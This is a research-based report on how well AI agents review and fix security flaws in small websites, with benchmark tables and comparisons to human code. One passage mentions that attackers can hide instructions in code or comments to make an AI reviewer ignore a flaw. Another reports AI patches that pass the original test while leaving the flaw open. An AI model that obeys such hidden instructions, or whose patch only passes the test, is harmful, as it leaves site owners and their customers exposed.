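Incident records include flaws that AI helped to create, but not flaws that an AI reviewer caught before anyone could exploit them. The strongest argument that AI makes small operators safer is that it can catch such flaws. This applies most to people like the freelancer, who has no second reviewer. A professional audit could easily cost more than the client is paying for the whole site, while an agent can review the code for a few dollars and would probably notice a comment stating that the login page doesn't check passwords.

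### How an AI review runs

An AI review follows roughly the same steps as a human specialist. Suppose the booking site shows each booking at a web address that ends in the booking's number. The agent reads the code and lists the places where a visitor can send input, including that number. It then traces the number to the query that fetches the booking, looking for a check that the booking belongs to the person asking. If it finds none, it reports a possible flaw that would let any customer read any booking by changing the number.

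The agent then tries to confirm the flaw, for example by using one test account to request another's booking. If the request succeeds, the agent writes a fix, repeats the request to make sure it now fails, and checks that customers can still open their own bookings. Products differ in how many of these steps they cover. Claude Code's built-in /security-review command reports flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security also has a cloud version that reviews new changes to a project on GitHub and prepares fixes for a person to look over, according to *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026).

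### How many flaws the reviewers find

The most useful independent test is SecPRBench, from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied agents' reports on their own work). It contains 265 changes that introduced real vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox. Each agent received one change and the project's code, with no hint about the flaw, and scored only if it explained the cause correctly.

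| Reviewer | Flaws found | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 | 7.3 |
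| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top four are too close to rank. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including its own, which could have favoured it, but a second model reached the same verdict in 96.9% of cases.

Specialised security products did not always beat a general coding agent. Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and produced more reports to read.

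In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A freelancer who acted on that report might fix something harmless and leave the real flaw in place. Agents found nearly three in four memory-handling errors, but only about half of the logic errors. Missing ownership checks are logic errors, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a booking site. However, the projects in SecPRBench are far larger and written in other programming languages.

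Snyk, which sells code scanners, tested whole web applications. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, used 20 of them with 108 vulnerabilities, each of which they had shown to be exploitable. They compared AI reviewers with Snyk Code, their company's conventional scanner. The costs per application below follow from the paper's totals and leave out Snyk's licence fee:

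| Reviewer | Flaws found | Reports | Reports matching a known flaw | AI cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% | None |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 75% | $8.20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | 74% | $2.00 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 21% | $1.10 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 13% | $37.30 |

The scoring is harsh on Codex Security because a report had to point within two lines of the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws, but often pointed to the top of the function instead of the dangerous line a little below it. This imprecision matters less to a freelancer who hands the report to an agent than to someone fixing the code by hand.

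Not all reports that matched no known flaw are false alarms. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched reports were about kinds of problem the benchmark left out, such as passwords written into the code. The AI reviewers also found at least seven real flaws that Snyk's staff had missed when compiling the benchmark's list of flaws. Among reports about the kinds of flaw the benchmark covered, 69% of Snyk Code's and 81% of those from Claude Code with Opus 5 matched a known flaw.

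All the researchers work for Snyk, and some of the flaws were planted with the help of AI models, so the test could favour either side. A more serious limit for small operators is that only three of the 108 flaws involved broken access control, which lets users reach or change something that should be off limits. Claude Code found two or three of those, depending on the set-up, and Snyk Code found none. Broken access control was the most common type of flaw in the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited, so an AI reviewer may have a bigger advantage over a scanner on a booking site than the totals suggest, but three cases are too few to show it.

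Tal and colleagues improved Claude Code's security review by replacing its built-in command with a general request for a security audit. The built-in command tells the model to ignore or play down certain flaws, such as links that forward visitors to an address an attacker chose. On the 19 applications where both versions finished, the general request found 93 of 105 known flaws, compared with 83 for the built-in command, and cost 37% less. About the same share of reports matched a known flaw. Each version ran only once, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

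### What an audit costs and who confirms it

In a thorough review of 200 live applications, Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each. The audits used about 14 million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge) and 39 minutes of computing per application, for a total of 2.85 billion tokens.

The Snyk test gives a current price of about $1.70 to $2.10 per million tokens, based on two runs with Claude Opus 5 that used 27.8 million tokens for $57.44 and 46.6 million for $79.60. At those rates, an audit like Deng and colleagues' would cost $24 to $29 per application, and $5,000 to $6,000 for all 200. This estimate is rough because Deng and colleagues used other models, and prices per token vary widely. At the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna in the Snyk test, each audit would cost less than a dollar.

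Reviewing each change as it happens is also affordable. About two-thirds of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected had at least 25 recorded changes. At Claude Opus 5.5's price per change in SecPRBench, reviewing 25 changes would cost $11.

Confirming the results takes more effort than producing them. An AI agent first checked whether an attacker could reach each of the 2,125 distinct candidate flaws, and tried a harmless test against the live site. It discarded 838. The two researchers reviewed the remaining 1,287 and confirmed 1,186.

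Only 56% of the distinct candidate flaws passed both the agent's check and human review, but 92% of those the agent kept passed human review. An average application had about 11 candidates before the agent's check and six after it, nearly all of them real. An operator should therefore have an agent test each candidate before reading any. Human reviewers saw only the candidates the agent kept, so the final count leaves out any real flaws it rejected.

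A larger firm would give the last six reports to its security staff, but the freelancer would have to hire someone or decide alone. If a specialist took half an hour per report and charged $100 an hour, the bill would be $300, more than ten times the cost of the AI audit. The freelancer can test some reports without a specialist by using a second customer's account. Others, such as a weakness in how the site creates login sessions, are hard to judge without training.

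Skipping confirmation and telling the agent to fix everything would be reasonable if the fixes always worked and never broke anything.

### Whether the fixes work

An AI agent can stop an attack without removing the flaw behind it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 repair agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ software, each with an example attack that caused a crash. The best three agents stopped the example attack more than 97% of the time, but they stopped both the example and related attacks only 75% to 82% of the time. Only about half of the fixes also left the software's normal behaviour unchanged.

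On the booking site, a fix of this kind might stop customers from viewing each other's bookings but still let them cancel each other's. Another might close the hole by locking the receptionist out. The rates for a website could be better, since the researchers chose flaws whose cause lay outside the code that crashed. But 97% appears to be the figure an operator would get by only repeating the original attack.

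*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point from earlier research. It describes AI-written patches that simple variations on the original attack could still bypass, while human-written patches tended to change the structure of the code.

Fixes can also add new problems. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write small Python programs, had a model review them, and sent the results back for repair. Scanner findings fell by 9% to 54%, depending on the model, and by 29% to 69% when the repair request also included the scanners' results. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a kind of finding that the program did not have before.

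Repair narrowed the gap between the models. Before repair, programs by the weakest model averaged 2.03 findings and those by the strongest averaged 0.82. After repair with the scanners' results, all four models averaged between 0.48 and 0.64. A freelancer with a cheap model might therefore gain most from a cycle of scanning and repair. But the scanners that supplied the findings also graded the repairs, which may make the repairs look more effective than they were.

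The last step, checking the finished work, is a weak point if the agent relies on its own opinion. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents on ordinary programming and found that they were right 53% of the time when asked whether finished code was correct. Agents working alone completed 51% of projects made up of 20 successive requests. They completed 59% when they were told of each failed request and given one chance to repair it. The experiment didn't test security, but it suggests that a fixed test, such as checking that a request from the wrong customer fails, is more useful than asking the agent whether the fix worked.

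### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over nearly all code review. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft showing that human reviewers mostly comment on style and rarely catch deep errors. Reviewers also tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes the tests, and agents produce code faster than people can read it. Monperrus therefore proposes that an independent agent review every change and call in a person only when the risk is high or the agent is unsure.

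The paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from large companies. A freelancer has no human reviewer to replace, so her choice is between an AI review and none. The AI review is clearly better, as long as she doesn't mistake it for a guarantee. Monperrus also leaves people in charge of changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given, such as the physiotherapist's rules about who may read which notes.

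A model reviewing code may overlook the same kinds of flaw that it writes. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9%. If they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family come close to always missing the same flaws because they share training data. It also argues that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself.

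Models can often spot flaws in their own code, though. *Broken by Default* (2026) used 89 programs that a mathematical checker had proved to be flawed, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models flagged 70 of them (78.7%), close to the roughly 70% that Sun and colleagues found. But every program in that test was flawed, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

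Using a model from a different company as a reviewer may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors, most of which had nothing to do with security. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus.

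*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that the benefit of review also depends on which model wrote the code. On programming problems, GPT-5.5 improved its answers by reviewing them, but Claude Opus 4.7 improved its answers only a little, perhaps because it had already checked its work more carefully.

Using models from several companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. Together, the eight models in SecPRBench missed 23 of 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed only about one flaw in 5,000, so together they would probably have found all 265. Shared training may be one cause, but some flaws are hard to find, and human reviewers might have missed them too.

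AI reviewers also have a weakness that human reviewers don't. Monperrus acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions in code or comments that make the AI ignore a flaw. The freelancer wouldn't write such instructions, but a hostile package could contain them.

### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies have often given selected organisations first access to their strongest models for finding vulnerabilities, so that defenders can use them before attackers do. They have released security products in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the forerunner of Codex Security began as a private test in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed it and began offering a preview to customers on its Enterprise, Business and Edu plans, which would leave out a freelancer with an individual subscription. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates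 the scanner*, reports that in July the company published the code of its command-line tool but kept access to the scanner restricted.

A delay in getting newer models can matter, because a small operator who is one generation behind would have a noticeably weaker reviewer. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws in SecPRBench that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. However, Codex Security did worse than a general coding agent in the same test, so a freelancer may lose little by not having a specialised product. Small operators also benefit when the selected organisations maintain widely used browsers, databases or packages, but only once the operators install the resulting updates.

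Restricting access to a model slows attackers down only while the other models they can get are much weaker. Models that people can download and run on their own computers typically trail the best closed ones by some months, and no company can withdraw a model that an attacker has already downloaded. In SecPRBench, the gap varied between these open models. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tied with the leaders, while MiniMax M3, from another Chinese company, found less than half as many flaws.

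Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that attackers will often have the upper hand. The most damaging flaws tend to depend on rare combinations of conditions, and a defender with a limited budget cannot try them all. An attacker with a better model or more patience can try the ones the defender didn't. Code that is hard to attack with this year's models may be easy to attack with next year's. The 58 extra flaws that GPT-6 Sol found support this, since only the model had changed. Operators should therefore repeat their pre-launch review when much better models come out.

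The argument is weaker for small websites. It depends on there being too much code for anyone to search thoroughly, but the median vibe-coded application has about 8,000 lines, and many of its flaws are ordinary omissions that a careful reader could spot. The owner can also give a reviewer the source code, which an outsider often doesn't have. Escape's scan from the outside suggests that having the source makes many flaws much easier to find. The owner loses this advantage if the code is public or if they never run a review.

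Attackers can scan many sites and exploit whichever flaws they find. Escape examined 5,600 applications with largely automated tools, and a criminal could do the same without worrying about the law. As AI prices fall, checking each site costs less, so small operators can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack.

### Installing fixes in time

After a flaw in a popular package becomes public, attackers can look for every site that uses it. They often start within days, and sometimes before a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that security vendors took 52 days on average to fix vulnerabilities in 2021. Any delay by the freelancer in installing the fix adds to that time.

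There is little evidence on how quickly small operators install updates, because the surveys and breach reports discussed earlier don't follow individual websites. The closest evidence is GitGuardian's finding that most owners of leaked keys had not cancelled them years later. Replacing a key is simpler than updating a login toolkit and testing the site afterwards, so small operators are probably slow to install updates too.

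Agents could help a good deal here, because installing a known fix is routine and the operator can check the result by making a booking and logging in. But an agent that reviews only new changes may never look at a finished site again. If nobody has changed the booking site for six months, the agent has nothing to review when someone finds a vulnerability in the site's login toolkit. The freelancer therefore needs a scheduled check of the site's packages against published vulnerabilities, and a backup in case an update breaks something.

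## Comparisons with human-written code and other alternatives

An agent is only one way to get a booking site built and kept up to date. Whether it makes the physiotherapist's customers safer depends on the counterfactual, meaning what she would otherwise have used. A site with four flaws would be a step down from a well-run booking service, but it could be a step up from a ten-year-old site that nobody maintains. A small operator who doesn't use an agent has five realistic choices:

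| Option | Who writes the code | Who fixes flaws found after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Write it unaided | The operator | The operator |
| Hire a freelancer | The freelancer | The freelancer, if the client keeps paying |
| Install a plugin | The plugin's maker | The maker writes the fix and the operator installs it |
| Rent a hosted service | The provider | The provider |
| Use no software | Nobody | There is nothing to fix |

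If an agent builds the site, the operator still has to notice each later problem and get it fixed. Nearly all the research compares AI-written code with human-written code, which covers the first two options. The results conflict, largely because researchers chose the code in different ways.

### Replaying mistakes that people made

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot on 153 vulnerabilities that developers had introduced in open-source C and C++ projects. The researchers, who later ran the 25-person Copilot trial described earlier, restored each file to the point just before the flawed lines and let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the flaw in 51 cases (33.3%), wrote the developers' eventual fix in 39 (25.5%), and wrote something else in the other 63 (41.2%).

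The paper concludes that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but its design can't support that conclusion. The sample includes only cases that a person got wrong, so the human failure rate is 100% by definition. Suppose Copilot and an average programmer each make a certain mistake one time in three. If researchers collect only the occasions when the programmer made it, Copilot will appear to make it a third as often, and so would a second programmer. The researchers also didn't check the 63 other answers for flaws. If all of them were insecure, Copilot's failure rate would be 75%.

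Figures for whole human-written applications are scarce. Asare and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the software company Synopsys, which found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 91% of vibe-coded applications, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the Synopsys report is about open-source components and the audit by Deng and colleagues covered flaws of every kind. The closest category in their audit, supply chain failures, affected only 28% of applications. Most of those applications were new, so their packages had had little time to go out of date.

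### Giving people and models the same job

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions that people had published on GitHub. They gave AI models the written description attached to each function and had each model write its own version, then ran one scanner over everything. These are the shares of functions with at least one security finding:

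| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In C, the human code had more high-severity findings than any model's (13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491), mainly because people left more memory errors. The Python results are the best guide for a booking site, since the study did not include JavaScript. Two of the three models wrote Python functions that were flagged about 45% more often than people's. The OpenAI model's Python code had 13,419 command injection findings, compared with 2,243 in the human code.

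The AI functions were about half as long, so the gap per line is wider still. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things like error handling and input checks. But the comparison probably favours the human-written functions, which came from established projects and may have had years of fixes. Each model wrote its version once, from a description, without seeing the rest of the project.

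The models are also old. The researchers tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner flagged about a third of its answers. They had picked those tasks because they tend to go wrong, so the result can't be compared with the 5.6% rate for human Python code.

### Changes to real projects

Programmers usually propose changes to open-source projects through pull requests, which maintainers can review before accepting. Kraishan (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026) gathered 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents and 4,027 from people, and searched the added code for text that often indicates a security flaw, such as a password written into the program. Such text appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

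Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line, all the differences between agents and people were negligible.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) has the opposite result. The company, which sells an AI code reviewer, found an average of 10.83 issues in 320 pull requests that involved AI and 6.45 in 150 that apparently did not. Its summary describes security issues as "up to 2.74×" higher, but the ratio for security as a whole was 1.57, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*. CodeRabbit treated pull requests with no sign of AI as human work, though some probably weren't. It also counted issues per pull request, so longer AI changes could account for part of the gap.

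Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Kraishan searched for eight kinds of suspicious text, which can't reveal a missing ownership check. CodeRabbit's security issues include insecure object references, flaws that let one customer open another's booking by changing its number. CodeRabbit therefore counted something closer to a booking site's main risk, but it also has more to gain from a high count.

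Kraishan's human and agent samples are also less well matched than they seem. All the human pull requests came from projects that agents had also contributed to, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the projects in the human sample. Every project had more than 100 stars, so most of them probably had maintainers who could reject bad changes, which a freelancer doesn't have.

The sessions in the SWE-chat collection are closer to the work of people without reviewers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, scanned each project before and after every commit and counted the new security findings per thousand added lines:

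| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 0.47 |

The rate hardly rose when people shared the writing with an agent, but it nearly quadrupled when the agent wrote almost everything. This is consistent with the danger coming from unread code, but the jobs developers hand over entirely may also differ from the ones they share, such as starting a new application with a login and a database.

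The 0.47 rate for agent-written commits also comes from little code. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, so the agent-written commits can have contributed at most about 6% of the lines. And the people in the first row had AI help too, because they had an agent open for questions and debugging.

Some researchers instead measure how projects change after adopting an AI tool, and compare that with the change in similar projects that adopted it later or never. This method is sound if the groups would otherwise have developed alike. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies it to the editor Cursor, and *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies it to agents. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which summarises both studies, scanner warnings rose by 30% after projects adopted Cursor and by roughly 18% after they adopted agents. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed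 from Cursor faded. The warnings cover every sort of problem in code, so vulnerabilities may not have risen by the same amounts.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* also reports a smaller loss of quality in projects that keep written instructions for agents alongside their code, but teams that write such instructions may simply be more careful.

None of these comparisons reports security results by team size. The closest evidence is a finding, cited in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, that AI-assisted code needs more rework and that a project's experienced core developers do most of it. A freelancer working alone has no such colleagues. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, more experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, with or without AI.

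### What a hired freelancer delivers

A client who hires a freelancer may assume that a professional will handle security. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up whose developer had just left. They hired 43 freelancers through the Freelancer marketplace, for €100 or €200 each, to write the sign-up code for a photo-sharing site. They asked about half of the freelancers to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the rest.

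A site should scramble passwords with a one-way method before storing them. A strong method, such as bcrypt or PBKDF2, is also deliberately slow, so a thief with a copy of the database can't quickly guess the passwords. The table shows the freelancers' first submissions, except for one person who suspected that the job was a study.

| First version | Security not mentioned (21 people) | Security requested (21 people) |
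|---|---|---|
| Any one-way scrambling | 4 (19%) | 13 (62%) |
| A strong method | 2 (10%) | 6 (29%) |

If a first version left passwords readable, the researchers usually pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who got that message, 12 switched to one-way scrambling and six used something reversible, such as base64. A real client might never have sent the message, because noticing the problem required looking inside the database. Neither the higher fee nor more experience with Java made a significant difference, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only large effects.

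Asking for security helped with freelancers, as it does with agents, but the client has to know to ask. On password storage, current AI tools probably do better than many freelancers working alone. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, sites built without AI were about twice as likely to store passwords weakly as those built with Gemini. But password storage has a standard fix, which suits AI. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, which set harder tasks, nobody wrote fully secure code, with or without Copilot.

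People who code without AI may still copy code from elsewhere. At least 16 of the 43 freelancers copied their password code from the internet, and six of those copied the outdated MD5 method. Most developers now use AI tools, so a client who hires a freelancer to avoid AI-written code may well get it anyway. The client is mainly paying for the freelancer's judgement about that code and, if the contract covers it, maintenance.

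### Plugins, hosted services and paper

If the physiotherapist's website already runs on a system such as WordPress, she can add bookings with a plugin, a ready-made extension. A popular plugin runs on thousands of sites, so researchers have a reason to inspect it, and a flaw they find may get a CVE and a fix. Attackers can also use the CVE to learn what to look for on sites that haven't updated. A plugin therefore suits an owner who switches on automatic updates better than one who installs it and forgets it.

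Counts of plugin vulnerabilities can't show whether plugins are more dangerous than custom code, because flaws in custom code almost never get a CVE. A plugin with ten CVEs may be safer than a custom booking form with none, because people have looked for the plugin's flaws and its maker has fixed them. The applications an AI agent builds also depend on other people's code, in outside packages that need updates.

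With a hosted booking service, the provider writes the code, installs the updates, keeps the backups and watches for attacks. A provider with thousands of clinics can afford security staff, and a fix for one clinic protects the rest. But a single flaw can expose every clinic at once, so the provider is a more attractive target. The physiotherapist still has to protect her own account. Even on the best-run service, a stolen password would give an attacker access to her customers' records, and fewer than half of the UK's micro businesses require two-factor authentication.

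A paper diary can't be attacked online, though it can burn or go missing. But few businesses without booking software use only paper. Their customers also send emails and texts, so messages describing a customer's pain stay in an ordinary inbox for years. A booking site may move this data somewhere safer or just create a second copy.

Nobody appears to have tested a plugin, a hosted service and an agent-built site side by side. The argument for hosted services is therefore based on who does the security work rather than on measured flaws.

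### Fewer flaws each, more flaws in total

AI could make each application safer and still leave more flaws in the world, because it makes applications cheaper to build. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 small businesses each have one application with six flaws. AI then halves the flaws per application, and the number of applications triples:

Before: 100 × 6 = 600 flaws

After: 300 × 3 = 900 flaws

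The total rises by half.

Whether people are worse off depends on what the 200 extra applications replaced. If they replaced paper diaries, their 600 flaws are all new. If each replaced a neglected website with eight flaws, the old sites had 1,600 flaws. Including those makes the earlier total 2,200, which has since fallen to 900. Counting only AI-built software would miss this improvement.

Real growth is hard to measure. Lovable's count of new applications would overstate it, since few of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected had a working live site. Many of the rest are presumably experiments that hold no customer data.

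### Three operators

The first case is a developer with ten years' experience who builds booking sites for clinics and would otherwise write them by hand. If she reads and edits the agent's code, the evidence suggests that the security of each site changes little. The trials with people mostly found no significant difference, and Baumann and colleagues' rates for shared and human-only code are close. This conclusion is moderately firm because different kinds of study agree, though none of the trials with a comparison group used a current agent.

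Her sites probably become less secure if she stops reading the code, but the direct evidence for that is mostly one set of scanner findings. If she spends some of the time she saves on AI reviews and on testing access rules, her sites could well become safer than the ones she wrote by hand, because she had no second reviewer before, though this is untested. She could also lose that gain by taking on three times as many clients and then falling behind on their updates.

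A shop owner who cancels a hosted online shop and has an agent build a replacement will probably end up less secure. The provider used to handle logins, updates, backups and monitoring, and the owner now has to handle them without knowing how to tell whether they are done well. Judging by Deng and colleagues' audit and Tenzai's tests, the new shop would probably also start with several security flaws.

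This conclusion is the strongest of the three, though it relies on inference, because the owner gives up professional maintenance and gets nothing equivalent. A badly run provider could reverse the result. The owner can avoid most of the loss by leaving payments and customer accounts with the provider and using the agent only for pages that hold no customer data.

For a firm with a neglected custom system, there is weak evidence that AI coding assistance improves security. A plumbing company might, for example, rely on a job-tracking system built by a freelancer who left in 2016, with packages that have had no updates for years. Naiakshina and colleagues' results suggest that such a system may well store passwords badly if nobody asked for anything better. A replacement built by an agent would start with newer packages, and current models usually handle password storage and database queries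 well.

The main risk in replacing the old system is losing its access rules. The old code may stop one plumber from seeing another's customers, and if nobody mentions that rule, the agent may leave it out. The firm should have the agent list every access rule in the old system before writing the new one, then try to break each one in the new system. Repairing the old system would keep its rules and cost less, but Sun and colleagues found that agents copy flaws from surrounding code. If the firm does replace the old system, it also has to switch it off and delete its spare copies of the data, or it will have the flaws of both systems.

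No study has compared such systems before and after replacement. Even a good replacement will become less secure unless somebody installs its updates, and this firm has already neglected one system for a decade. A hosted job-tracking service, if it met the firm's needs, would probably be safer than either the old system or its replacement.
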